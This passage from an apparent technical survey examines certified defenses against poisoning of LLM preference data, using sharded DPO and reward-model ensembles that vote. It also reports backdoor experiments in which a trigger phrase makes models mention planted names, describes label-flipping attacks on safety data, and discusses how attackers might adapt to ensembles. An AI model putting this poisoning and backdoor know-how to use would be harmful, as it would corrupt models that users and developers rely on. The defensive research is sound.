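For validity, the members vote on the prompt followed by the opening of the harmful text, and the framework checks whether an attacker could force the next harmful token. An attacker who wants the exact phrase must win every one of these votes, so a single token that can't be forced is enough to block it. The framework applies a stricter standard and uses the smallest number over all positions, which belongs to the token that is easiest to force. The guarantee therefore covers each token separately, even if the ensemble has already written everything before it.

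A certificate against one phrase doesn't cover its paraphrases. Ruling out an instruction to "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't rule out "combine ammonia and bleach", and nobody can list every harmful answer. Validity certificates are much more useful when the possible outputs form a short, fixed list.

Voting on every token also makes each member wait for the others before it continues. Under the framework's alternative, phrase voting, each member writes $m$ tokens alone and the ensemble picks the most common phrase. Phrase votes can be more or less robust than token votes, depending on whether the minority or the majority is split. Suppose 11 members write the same refusal and the other nine all begin with "I" but continue in three different ways, three members each. The vote on the first token is 11–9, while the phrase vote is 11–3–3–3, a margin of 8 instead of 2. If the majority's members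 differ in their wording, phrase voting splits their votes instead. If each member independently sides with the majority 80% of the time on each of five successive choices, only about a third of the members end up with the same phrase.

With five-token phrases, OLMo-1B and Gemma2-2B had about the same validity as with token voting, and about the same stability over the first ten tokens. Phrase voting cuts the work of checking validity by about a factor of $m$, because the members no longer need a new prompt for every harmful token.

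For conversations and groups of prompts, the framework adapts the collective certificate of Chen and colleagues, in which one set of corrupted members has to change many outputs at once. The motivating example is a user who receives dangerous advice and asks "Are you sure?", so the attack has to produce a harmful reply both times. The preprint's theorem describes the result of the optimization as the share of answers preserved, but the printed program gives the share changed, so the preserved share is one minus the result.

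### Twenty DPO policies

The TPA team tested this approach on preference tuning with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They split the data into 20 shards and trained a DPO policy on each, starting from OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B or Qwen1.5-4B, three open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model.

The stability table compares a plain majority vote with the run-off vote of Rezaei and colleagues and with the collective certificate computed over batches of 100 prompts. The left-hand figures give the share of test prompts whose first token provably doesn't change. The right-hand figures give the average number of tokens at the start of the answer that provably don't change.

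| Model and rule | First token, budget 1 | Budget 5 | Budget 9 | Stable tokens, budget 1 | Budget 5 | Budget 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, majority | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% | 6.14 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| OLMo, run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 8.09 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| OLMo, collective | 95.1% | 71.6% | 46.3% | 7.28 | 1.83 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, majority | 86.3% | 45.2% | 9.6% | 5.75 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Gemma, run-off | 100% | 90.6% | 42.4% | 8.31 | 3.18 | 0.78 |
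| Gemma, collective | 88.4% | 54.4% | 9.4% | 6.95 | 1.64 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, majority | 91.8% | 67.4% | 22.5% | 6.30 | 2.08 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, run-off | 100% | 94.8% | 53.9% | 7.96 | 4.52 | 1.30 |
| Qwen, collective | 93.0% | 70.0% | 22.1% | 7.49 | 2.45 | 0.44 |

A plain vote of 20 members survives a budget of 9 only if it is unanimous, or 19–1 with a tie-break that favors the winner. Gemma's 9.6% therefore means its members agreed this closely on the first token for only about one prompt in ten.

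The run-off helps a great deal, and it certified every first token against one poisoned comparison. It can't certify a token when the votes split evenly between two, so no test prompt can have had an even split.

The collective certificate adds little here. At a budget of 9, it is slightly below the plain vote for Gemma and Qwen. An exact solution on the same prompts could not be lower, so the cause may be the batches or a solver that stopped early.

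A certified prefix of a few tokens gives some protection, because many jailbreaks work by making a model open with "Sure" instead of a refusal, and a model that has written "Sorry, I can't" usually goes on to refuse. But the text can still become harmful after the prefix, as in "Sorry, I can't recommend this, but the steps are". Beyond the prefix, the attacker can steer any vote in which the clean members are divided. With a plain vote and an attack budget of five comparisons, only about 0.01% of the harmlessness data alone, the average stable prefix is just one or two tokens.

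For validity, the team used the dataset's helpful but potentially unsafe response to each test prompt as the forbidden text. They measured how far into that text the ensemble could prevent an attacker from forcing the next token, assuming the ensemble had already written everything before that token.

| Model and rule | First token, budget 1 | Budget 5 | Budget 9 | Valid tokens, budget 1 | Budget 5 | Budget 9 |
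|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, TPA | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% | 20.78 | 19.34 | 9.21 |
| OLMo, TPA collective | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 26.13 | 24.96 | 22.85 |
| Gemma, TPA | 100% | 98.5% | 26.2% | 20.49 | 18.45 | 8.19 |
| Gemma, TPA collective | 100% | 100% | 95.5% | 25.56 | 24.25 | 21.52 |
| Qwen, TPA | 100% | 95.6% | 38.6% | 25.43 | 21.84 | 8.56 |
| Qwen, TPA collective | 100% | 100% | 92.6% | 26.64 | 24.91 | 21.16 |

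At a budget of 5, an attacker could change Gemma's first token on up to 55% of prompts but could force the specified harmful token on at most 1.5%. At a budget of 9, this gap mostly disappears. The harmful token then has at least nine votes and wins unless nine or more of the 11 clean members agree on another token, which is nearly as much agreement as stability requires. The 20-token horizons are impressive, but they apply only to the exact wording of one response per prompt.

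The collective validity figures at a budget of 9 look too good. Nine corrupted members can force an unvoted token only if at least three clean members dissent from the leading token, when the target loses ties. If the attacker picks nine of the 20 members at random, three given dissenters all stay clean with probability

$$\frac{11 \cdot 10 \cdot 9}{20 \cdot 19 \cdot 18} \approx 14\%$$

The chance is higher if there are more dissenters, if the target already has votes, or if the target wins ties. A random set of nine members therefore breaks, on average, at least 14% of the prompts that nine members can break when each prompt is attacked separately, and some fixed set must do at least as well. For OLMo, TPA fails to certify 45% of the prompts, so one attack should break about 6.5% of all prompts, but the maximum in the table's collective row is 1%. The same calculation gives 10.7% for Gemma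 and 8.9% for Qwen, compared with maximums of 4.5% and 7.4% in the table.

So either TPA fails to certify many prompts that are safe, or the collective program omits some attacks. As printed in the preprint, the program lets the attacker use only members that already vote for the harmful token. This is the reverse of what its proof describes and would make the guarantee too strong. Until someone resolves this, the individual TPA rows are safer to rely on.

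### Five hundred tool-calling models

The strongest certificates in the same work come from a different task, in which language models call external tools, such as a search engine or a calendar, through a standard interface called the Model Context Protocol. The TPA team split 50,000 examples covering 150 tools from a dataset called Toucan into 500 shards of 100 examples and trained a small OLMo model on each. They used supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment involved no preference comparisons.

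Every valid call other than the ensemble's own choice counted as forbidden. For half of the test cases, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to force one of those calls. The maximum with 500 members is about 250, so the members were nearly unanimous in those cases. The ensemble picked the correct tool 67% of the time, against 40% for the model without fine-tuning. When only the last three layers were trained, accuracy fell to 54% and the median poisoning threshold fell to 163 examples.

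This ensemble has about the number of members and the shard size that a developer would need to withstand the 212 poisoned comparisons in the jailbreak experiment. It shows that 100 examples per member can be enough for near-unanimity. But choosing a tool is a narrow decision, often with one correct answer that the prompt makes fairly clear. The DPO policies, each trained on a twentieth of a much larger dataset, agreed far less about how to begin a sentence. In this setting, a list of 149 forbidden tools also covers everything the attacker might want, which no list of phrases does for open-ended answers.

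### Sampling from the minimum

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which also trains DPO policies on disjoint subsets of the comparisons. Its aim is to stop over-optimization rather than to defend against attackers. As DPO training continues, the loss keeps improving but the answers eventually get worse, because the policy exploits preferences it has estimated from too little data. If only one of several separately trained policies gives a response high probability, that policy is probably exploiting such an estimate.

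PEPO divides the comparisons into $L$ equal subsets and trains one LoRA adapter on each, with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. If $\pi_\ell(y \mid x)$ is the probability that member $\ell$ gives to response $y$, then the ensemble's probability is proportional to the lowest of them:

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \min_{\ell}\; \pi_\ell(y \mid x)\, e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}$$

The factor with $\zeta_\ell$ gives the members a common zero, much like subtracting a reference score from a reward model.

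Summing the minimum probability over all possible responses is infeasible, so PEPO uses rejection sampling. It draws a response from one member, computes the response's probability under every member, and keeps it with probability equal to the lowest of these values divided by the drawing member's own. For example, if the drawing member assigns a response probability 0.004 and the lowest probability under any member is 0.001, PEPO keeps the response a quarter of the time. If it rejects the response, it draws again, so sampling takes longer when the members disagree more. A version that needs less compute takes the minimum probability for each possible next token and rescales the probabilities at every step.

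The theory covers problems with a finite number of prompts and responses. Ordinary DPO needs data that cover every possible response, including bad ones that a good policy would never write. PEPO's bound depends only on how well the data cover the responses of the policy it competes with. The bound requires $L$ to be at least

$$\tfrac{7}{2}\log\frac{|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2}{\delta}$$

for $|\mathcal{X}|$ prompts, $|\mathcal{A}|$ responses and a failure probability of $\delta$. With 1,000 prompts, 1,000 responses and $\delta = 0.05$ that comes to 84 members. The estimation error also grows with $L$, so the theory recommends the smallest $L$ that meets the condition.

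In practice, two or three members were enough. Barla and colleagues tuned models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many language models, and measured how often a judge preferred the tuned model's answers to the starting model's. Standard DPO improved for the first few passes through the data and then got markedly worse. The token-by-token version of PEPO improved and then leveled off, with $L = 3$ members for Llama and $L = 2$ for the 7-billion-parameter models. On two of the models, Zephyr and Mistral, adding members made the answers worse because each member saw less data.

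| Model | PEPO, token by token | $\chi^2$PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The table gives each method's win rate at its best epoch. The two rival methods are also designed to prevent over-optimization, but their guarantees require knowing how the responses in the dataset were generated. On Llama after one epoch, rejection sampling had a higher win rate than the token-by-token version but generated answers more slowly.

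These results suggest that training on a few disjoint shards need not lower quality, and can raise it compared with a DPO run that goes on too long. PEPO is still not a poisoning defense. Data can leak between members, because $\zeta_\ell$ for a prompt that appears in the dataset depends on the comparisons in the other members' subsets. The analysis also assumes that repeated comparisons are spread evenly over the subsets, which assigning comparisons by hash doesn't do.

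As with reward scores, taking the minimum lets a poisoned member veto any response. Suppose there are two members, and the clean one refuses a harmful request 99.9% of the time and complies 0.1% of the time. If the poisoned member does the opposite, both minimums are 0.001, so after renormalizing, the ensemble complies half the time. If the poisoned member refuses only once in a million attempts, the ensemble complies about 99.9% of the time.

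Barla and colleagues suggest that, to catch hallucinations, a model using rejection sampling could answer "I do not know" if the sampler fails too many times. The same limit would also give partial protection against poisoning. For a prompt outside the training data, where $\zeta_\ell$ plays no part, each draw returns a given response with its minimum probability across the members, which is no higher than any clean member's. With at most 16 draws, the ensemble's chance of returning a harmful answer is therefore at most 16 times the clean member's, or 1.6% in the example. The bound requires only one clean member and no list of forbidden phrases. However, a single poisoned member can make the system answer "I do not know" to everything.

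The token-by-token version, which the large experiments used, has no such limit because it rescales at every step. A poisoned member that puts nearly all its probability on "Sure" can make the ensemble's response begin with "Sure" whenever the clean members give that word even a small probability, and the clean members must then continue from that word. In a majority vote among three members, "Sorry" would still win if the two clean members agreed on it.

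## Tests against actual attacks

A vote among 20 members can withstand at most 10 poisoned comparisons, but the attacks that worked on single language models used a couple of hundred or more. Only experiments can show how partitioned training fares against attacks of that size. Mihnea Ghitu and Matthew Wicker ran such an experiment in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, expecting their certificates to understate the protection.

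### A planted name against 20 voting policies

The attack, called content injection, comes from PoisonBench. It aims to make the model mention a chosen term whenever the prompt contains a trigger. Ghitu and Wicker rewrote the preferred response in about 10% of Anthropic's comparisons to mention either Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The trigger was an ordinary phrase, "What do you think?", at the end of the prompt.

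The next test compared one DPO policy trained on all the data with 20 policies, each trained on one shard, that voted on every token. The test was run at two temperatures. Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is, and at 0.25 a model nearly always picks its most probable token.

Two numbers measure the attack. Let $f^{\text{trig}}$ and $f^{\text{no-trig}}$ be how often the poisoned model mentions the name with and without the trigger, and $f^{\text{clean}}$ how often a model trained the same way on clean data mentions it. Then

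$$\text{attack success} = f^{\text{trig}} - f^{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{stealth score} = 1 - \big|f^{\text{no-trig}} - f^{\text{clean}}\big|$$

If a clean model mentions Tesla in 1% of its answers, and a poisoned model mentions it in 36% with the trigger and 4% without, attack success is 35% and the stealth score is 97%. The table gives attack success for every model and name.

| Model | Name | One model, temperature 0.25 | 20 members, 0.25 | One model, 0.8 | 20 members, 0.8 |
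|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Immigration | 9.08% | 0.00% | 15.7% | 0.00% |
| OLMo-1B | Trump | 35.7% | 1.49% | 47.0% | 1.86% |
| OLMo-1B | Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.56% | 37.1% | 2.97% |
| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 34.2% | 2.75% | 48.9% | 5.73% |
| Gemma2-2B | Immigration | 1.33% | 0.29% | 3.34% | 0.44% |
| Gemma2-2B | Trump | 3.57% | 0.96% | 5.87% | 1.56% |
| Gemma2-2B | Starbucks | 4.53% | 0.37% | 8.40% | 0.89% |
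| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 10.9% | 0.52% | 13.3% | 1.11% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 33.6% | 3.72% | 40.5% | 2.90% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Trump | 26.8% | 1.41% | 32.3% | 1.48% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Starbucks | 8.87% | 0.29% | 11.9% | 0.22% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Tesla | 24.1% | 1.63% | 31.1% | 1.93% |

The ensemble did better than the single model in all 24 cases, and the average fell from 21% to 1.5%. Ghitu and Wicker describe a drop from 40–48% to below 6%, but only three of the single-model figures are above 40%. Gemma was hard to attack even without the ensemble. Its single-model figure never went above 13.3%, and for immigration at the lower temperature the ensemble could lower the figure by only about one percentage point.

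The stealth scores measure how often a model keeps the target name out of its ordinary answers, which the attack success figures don't show. At temperature 0.8, OLMo's single model scored 73.9%, meaning it mentioned Tesla in about a quarter of its ordinary answers, while the ensemble scored 93.6%. For Qwen, the ensemble scored 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than the single model in all eight cases.

Across all 24 cases, the single models departed from clean behavior by an average of 21 points with the trigger and 3.4 without it. The ensembles averaged 1.5 and 1.3, so the trigger had almost no effect on them. The stealth formula uses absolute values, so some of the departures without the trigger could be downward.

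### Why the attack faded

No certificate covers these results. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes majority-vote defenses as assuming that only a small share of the dataset is poisoned, but the certificate's condition is much stricter. Ten percent of the harmlessness comparisons alone is about 4,250, more than 400 times the number that 20 members can provably withstand. Spread over 20 shards, that is more than 200 poisoned comparisons in each. Every member therefore trained on data that was 10% poisoned, as the single model did, so clean members can't explain the ensemble's protection.

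The members may simply have learned less. Ghitu and Wicker kept total training equal, giving the single model 5,000 steps and each member 250. At 80 comparisons per step, the batch size for OLMo and Gemma, the single model processed 400,000 comparisons, counting repeats, of which about 40,000 were poisoned. Each member processed 20,000, of which about 2,000 were poisoned. The single model and the members went through their own data equally often, but each member took a twentieth as many steps away from a starting model that did not tend to bring up Tesla.

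The settings list a single warmup of 100 steps, during which the learning rate rises to its peak, and give no separate figure for the members. If the members used the same warmup, it took up 40% of their training. That wouldn't have weakened them much further, since the rate averages half its peak during both the warmup and the decay that follows.

Members that learn less about a planted name presumably also learn less about being helpful and harmless. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare the two systems' answers on ordinary prompts, so it is unknown whether, or how much, the defense lowers answer quality. Their phrase-voting experiments hint at some loss. The later phrases of an answer were more robust than the early ones because the members drifted into the same stock sentences and refusals. Ghitu and Wicker add that having little data in each shard strengthens this effect. Falling back on stock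 sentences would also keep an ensemble from mentioning Starbucks.

Voting can also suppress a name that every member has fully learned. Suppose that at some point in an answer each member would write "Tesla" with probability 30% and one particular other word with probability 70%. A single model would write "Tesla" 30% of the time, but twenty members drawing independently would give it a majority less than 2% of the time. This effect doesn't require partitioning, since 20 draws from the same poisoned model would do the same. Voting can also help the attacker. If each member wrote "Tesla" with probability 60%, it would win the vote about 76% of the time. Even at 30%, "Tesla" would usually win if the other 70% were scattered over many words.

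Random sampling probably explains little of the drop at temperature 0.25, though. At that temperature, the 30% in the example shrinks to about 3% for a single model, before any voting. Yet the single models' average attack success was still 18%, compared with 25% at 0.8, so on most of the affected prompts the poisoned model must have given higher probability to a path that led to the name. The ensemble's average at 0.25 was 1.2%. Either its individual members didn't favor such paths, or they did so on different prompts and at different places in the answer, and their votes for the name rarely coincided.

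Running each of the 20 members alone on the same triggered prompts would show whether the ensemble mentions the name less often because of voting or because its members learned the backdoor weakly. The members already exist, so this requires only some extra generation. If a lone member mentions the name about as often as the single model does, voting explains the ensemble's lower rate, but if it mentions the name about as rarely as the ensemble does, 250 steps were too few to plant the backdoor and voting contributed nothing.

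A second ensemble of 20 policies, each trained for 250 steps on a random sample of the whole dataset, would show whether the shards need to be disjoint. They probably don't at 10% poison. The result would help a developer choose between a partitioned ensemble and a single policy that stops training earlier, which would take far less compute to run.

### Two reward models that filter each other's data

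Other work uses the ensemble members to clean the data during training. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) introduce Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models in parallel. In each shared batch, each model selects the comparisons whose recorded choice it assigns the highest probability, and the other model trains only on those. With a batch of 10 and an expected noise rate of 20%, each model trains on the 8 comparisons its partner selected. Across epochs, the method orders the comparisons from easy to hard, based on the gap between the two responses' scores, so that the two models develop at a similar pace.

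The models select data for each other because a model that filters by its own loss tends to keep the mistakes it has already learned. A variant in which each model selected its own data did worse.

The two models' training data isn't disjoint, since either model may train on any comparison. Even a comparison that neither trains on affects the ranking that decides which others are selected, so the method has no certificate. Zhang and colleagues write that noisy preferences can come from malicious attacks, but they tested the method by flipping 20% or 40% of the labels at random. Their reward models started from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, and the table gives accuracy averaged over several test sets.

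| Labels flipped at random | Standard reward model | Collaborative Reward Modeling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4% | 76.9% | 4.4 points |
| 20% | 67.8% | 74.2% | 6.4 points |
| 40% | 63.4% | 68.2% | 4.8 points |

Most of the collaborative pair's advantage existed before any labels were flipped, presumably because the original datasets already contain many doubtful labels. With 40% of labels flipped, the standard model lost 9.0 points and the collaborative pair lost 8.7. The largest gain Zhang and colleagues highlight, 9.94 points at 40% noise, is for models trained on Anthropic's comparisons and tested on RewardBench, an outside benchmark. On held-out comparisons from Anthropic's data, the gain at that noise level was 1.1 points.

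The method was also applied to DPO, with two policies reviewing preference data for each other. With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers to the reference answers on 80% of helpfulness prompts, compared with 70% for ordinary DPO. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 71% and 61%.

Accuracy may understate the damage in tests like these. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's data and found that the reward models' accuracy did not track the size of their score gaps. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap for DeBERTa, a small text-reading model, and swapping about 33% halved it for Gemma-2-2B. A gap that shrinks from 2 to 1 still ranks the pair correctly, so accuracy doesn't change. But the smaller gaps do affect a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because halving every gap has the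 same effect on the objective as doubling $\beta$. This would harm an ensemble less if its members only vote on pairs than if the developer averages their scores. The correlation between length and reward also rose from 0.16 to 0.39 as more labels were swapped, and voting can't correct a bias toward length if every member shares it.

A filter that keeps plausible comparisons should be good at removing random flips, which contradict the rest of the data. How well it would work against a deliberate attack depends on the attack. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, describe one that such a filter might well catch. They trained a reward model on about 102,000 safety comparisons, used a sparse autoencoder to find 32 internal features related to safety, and flipped the labels on the comparisons where the preferred response was most clearly the safer one. Flipping a small share substantially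 lowered the score on RewardBench's safety questions and left the chat score almost unchanged. Because these flips reverse the clearest safety judgments, a partner model that had learned anything about safety would rate them as implausible. However, the researchers tested the attack only on single reward models.

The PoisonBench attack looks much harder to filter out. Its preferred responses are ordinary answers with a name added, so the recorded choices seem plausible. Once one of the two models has learned the association, it will rate such comparisons as especially believable and pass them on. The filter also requires an estimate of the noise rate, which Zhang and colleagues knew because they had set it. The estimate can be rough, since they got competitive results keeping anywhere from 70% to 90% of each batch.

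COBRA (Haider et al., 2025) relies on consensus among several reward models. Shi et al. group it with heuristic and ensemble-based filters of preference data. Consensus is evidence against poisoning only if most of the models were not poisoned, a condition that disjoint shards and a small poison budget would provide.

### Attackers who plan for the ensemble

Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover an attacker who knows the model, the dataset, the training order and the settings. The attack in their experiment used none of that knowledge. It was designed for single models, and the same poisoned comparisons went to both systems, so the 1.5% average comes from a test against an attacker who didn't know what the defense was. There seems to be no published attack on preference data designed to defeat a partitioned or voting ensemble.

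The closest related test used images and a different kind of defense. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) divides the training set into groups by how well the images train together, and the defense works only if the poisoned images end up in a few groups. An attacker who knows this can run the same grouping on the clean data and then poison an equal fraction of every group. Against that attacker, the defense succeeded in 20 of 24 scenarios on CIFAR-10, compared with 22 of 24 against an attacker who didn't adapt. This is encouraging for the clustering defense but is little evidence about voting, which doesn't try to gather the poisoned data in one place.

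Assigning data to shards by hash spreads the poison evenly without any effort from the attacker, so the 10% experiment already tested an evenly spread attack. The result then depends on how much poison a single member can tolerate before its vote changes, which the experiment didn't isolate.

An attacker can also target outputs on which the clean members are nearly tied. The certified figures show many of these, especially for Gemma. An attacker who only wants a name mentioned somewhere has even more opportunities, because they can target any point in the answer where the members are split.

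Partitioning should disrupt attacks that depend on a precise combination of comparisons, such as the few label flips that Yang and colleagues combine in their linear setting. If seven flips were hashed into 20 shards, most would land alone in a shard, and each affected member would be pushed in a direction the attacker didn't intend. To restore the attack, the attacker would have to place a working combination in each of a majority of shards, which would require knowing the hash function. This is an inference from the linear case, and nobody seems to have tested it on a language model.

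Partitioned reward models have had no comparable test. Such a test would have to examine the reward models as well as the policy trained on them. Rando and Tramèr concluded from their failures with PPO that RLHF may be inherently robust to small amounts of poisoned annotations. If a developer attacked a partitioned ensemble, trained a policy on its scores and found no backdoor, the protection might therefore have come from PPO rather than from partitioning. Checking how the ensemble's members rank triggered pairs before reinforcement learning begins would show whether partitioning had worked. A single reward model already fails this check when 0.5% of the data is poisoned.

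## What splitting costs and how many shards to use

Using more shards adds members to the vote but leaves each one fewer comparisons to train on. The certified radius can therefore rise or fall, and answer quality can fall even when the radius rises.

### The average radius

Suppose a developer splits $N$ comparisons into $k$ shards, and the resulting members each pick the better response in a share $p$ of test pairs. The value of $p$ depends on the shard size, $N/k$. On an average pair, $kp$ members vote for the better response and $k(1-p)$ for the worse one, so the average margin is

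$$kp - k(1-p) = k(2p-1)$$

The radius is about half the margin, or $k(p-\tfrac12)$ on average. This average counts a pair's radius as negative when the majority picks the worse response, because the certificate then applies to a wrong choice.

Members often make the same mistakes, since they start from the same model and find the same pairs hard. Shared mistakes change which pairs the certificate protects, but not the average radius, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its terms are correlated. If 20 members are each right 70% of the time and ties go to the better response, the average radius is 4 either way. The table shows how often the ensemble provably keeps the better response when the members' errors are independent and when all members are wrong on the same pairs.

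| Poison budget | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 70% |
| 2 | 89% | 70% |
| 4 | 61% | 70% |
| 6 | 24% | 70% |
| 8 | 4% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 70% |

An ensemble withstands small attacks better when its models' errors are independent, and large attacks better when they are identical. With identical errors, every vote is 20–0, so the radius is at its maximum of 10 on every pair, including the 30% that the ensemble gets wrong. A developer therefore can't find those errors from the size of the radius alone.

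### How small a shard can be

The formula is useful only with a measured value of $p$ for each shard size. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) provide such measurements in *ResponseRank*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a reward model on increasingly large portions of MultiPref, a dataset in which people compared pairs of responses. The full training set had about 5,800 comparisons after they dropped ties, and the smallest portion, 10%, had about 580. They tested each reward model on held-out MultiPref pairs and on RewardBench, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

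The next table takes the results for standard Bradley-Terry training with two passes through the data and applies them to a dataset of 160,000 comparisons. This assumes the curve would look the same for shards of that dataset.

| Comparisons per shard | Shards | Accuracy, MultiPref | Average radius | Accuracy, RewardBench | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 276 | 71.8% | 60 | 61.9% | 33 |
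| 1,160 | 138 | 73.5% | 32 | 64.9% | 21 |
| 2,900 | 55 | 74.2% | 13 | 71.9% | 12 |
| 5,800 | 28 | 74.2% | 7 | 77.8% | 8 |

Training on a tenth of the comparisons lowers accuracy by 2.4 points on familiar data and by 16 points on RewardBench. The RewardBench column is probably the better guide, because a reward model used in reinforcement learning has to score responses unlike those in its training data.

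Even so, the average radius keeps growing as the shards shrink, on both tests. The reason is easier to see with the shard size $n = N/k$ in the formula:

$$\text{average radius} = N\,\frac{p(n) - \tfrac12}{n}$$

Halving the shard size doubles the number of members, so the average radius rises unless the members lose at least half of their edge over a coin flip. Going from 5,800 comparisons per shard to 580 shrinks the edge on RewardBench from 27.8 points to 11.9, a loss of 57%, but the ensemble has ten times as many members, so the average radius still rises. The edge must collapse somewhere below 580 comparisons, as it did for the image classifiers that Levine and Feizi trained on very small shards, but Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test reward models on shards smaller than 580.

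Within the measured range, the average radius keeps increasing with the number of shards, so a developer choosing $k$ also has to set a minimum accuracy. Wang and Feizi propose estimating the largest acceptable number of shards as the dataset size divided by the number of examples one member needs to reach the target accuracy. They call this the data-to-complexity ratio. Estimating it requires training only a few single models on small portions of the data, not full ensembles.

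If the developer will accept a loss of 2 points, a shard of 1,160 comparisons is enough on MultiPref, which allows 138 shards. On RewardBench, staying within the same limit takes about 4,600 comparisons per shard, which allows 34 shards with an average radius of about 9.

The ratio is pessimistic, because a vote is usually more accurate than its members. Wang and Feizi measured the gain on a 1,000-class image task, where a single model trained on all the data was 52.5% accurate. With three shards, the members averaged 32.9% and their vote scored 35.9%. With 16 shards, the members averaged 10.9% and their vote scored 18.3%. Voting recovered only a small part of the accuracy that splitting had lost. The loss was much smaller when an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the top 100 guesses. The single model then scored 97.0%, and the ensembles scored between 83.2% and 92.7%.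 Choosing between two responses is in one sense easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, but a reward model's edge over chance is also small to begin with.

The reward-model curve is also relevant to hashing by annotator. Kaufmann and colleagues built the 10% portion by adding all of one annotator's data at a time, from a pool of 227 annotators, until they reached the target size. Their small training sets therefore reflect the tastes of a small part of the workforce, as a shard would if the developer assigned each account to one shard. This lowered performance only slightly on held-out pairs labeled by majority vote.

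### Protecting against 0.1% of the data

An attacker who changes 0.1% of 160,000 comparisons changes 160. To withstand that many, a vote needs at least 321 members even if they all agree, which leaves about 500 comparisons per shard. If the members are right 72% of the time, as on MultiPref, the average radius reaches 160 with about 730 shards of about 220 comparisons each. At the RewardBench accuracy of 62%, it needs about 1,340 shards of about 120 each. Both estimates assume that the members keep their accuracy on shards much smaller than any in the experiment.

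More data doesn't change these shard sizes, because at a fixed shard size the number of poisoned comparisons that the vote withstands grows in proportion to the dataset. A unanimous vote of $k$ members withstands about $k/2$ changes, which is a share $1/(2n)$ of the dataset when each shard holds $n$ comparisons. With 500 comparisons per shard, the certificate covers at most 0.1% of the data. Covering the 0.5% that Rando and Tramèr used against a reward model would take shards of 100.

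### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) argue in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that no defense can do much better than voting over shards. For a given test input, let $n$ be the smallest number of clean training examples from which some learning method gives the right answer with at least a fixed probability $\tau$. They conjecture that, for any method trained on $N$ examples, an attacker can reduce the chance of the right answer on that input to that of a blind guess by changing, on average, at most a constant times $N/n$ examples.

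Intuitively, if the attacker changes one example in every $n$, any sample large enough to learn from will usually contain a poisoned one. Wang and colleagues prove the relation in several simplified settings. In one, the learner has to memorize unrelated labels for $m$ different inputs. It needs about $m$ random examples before it is likely to have seen a given input, and the attacker only has to change the examples showing that input, which are about one in $m$. They also prove it when the learner can already sort the inputs into classes but doesn't know which label belongs to which class, and they analyze classes that follow overlapping Gaussian distributions.

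Voting over shards comes within a constant factor of this limit. If $n$ examples are enough for each member to favor the right answer by a clear margin, the developer can train $N/n$ members, and the radius is a fixed fraction of $N/n$. If the conjecture is true, a developer can substantially improve the defense only by finding a way to learn from fewer examples.

Wang and colleagues tested this on images by changing only the data augmentation, the random distortions used to get more out of a training set. On CIFAR-10, the improved members matched the accuracy of the old ones with half the data, and the vote provably withstood roughly twice as many changes. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, they needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the vote provably withstood more than three times as many changes.

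They also examined an apparent counterexample, a nearest-neighbor defense that withstood far more poisoned images than partitioning when the developer could accept low accuracy. The conjecture implies that such a defense must contain a more data-efficient learner. When they used a similar nearest-neighbor rule for the ensemble's members, partitioning became about as robust as the original defense.

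Kaufmann and colleagues' own training method offers a comparable gain for reward models. It uses the level of agreement among four annotators as a sign of how strong a preference is. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, it matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs, so a developer could make about 1.4 times as many shards at the same accuracy. But the method needs four labels per pair instead of one, which increases the total labeling effort.

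Noisy labels are a problem for the conjecture. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer response A to response B. A learner needs about 160 of their labels to identify the majority's choice with 90% probability. If 16,000 people label the pair, $N/n$ is 16,000/160 = 100. Splitting the labels into 100 shards of 160 gives a vote of about 90–10, which 40 flipped labels can't overturn. But counting all the labels together gives 8,800 to 7,200, so an attacker would have to flip 800 to reach a tie, which is eight times $N/n$. If only 51% prefer A, the factor is about 41, and it grows without limit as opinion approaches an even split, so no constant multiple of $N/n$ can cover every case.

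The simple count is itself a partitioned vote in which each member holds one label and is right 55% of the time. The example is therefore not evidence against partitioning, but it does show that making shards large enough for members to be accurate can lose most of the available protection. A reward model can't use shards of one label, because it has to generalize to pairs nobody labeled, and a member trained on one comparison would learn almost nothing about them.

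The conjecture also excludes learners that ignore their training data. For example, a classifier that labels every input "cat" needs no training examples, and poisoning cannot affect it.

### Fixed counts and growing datasets

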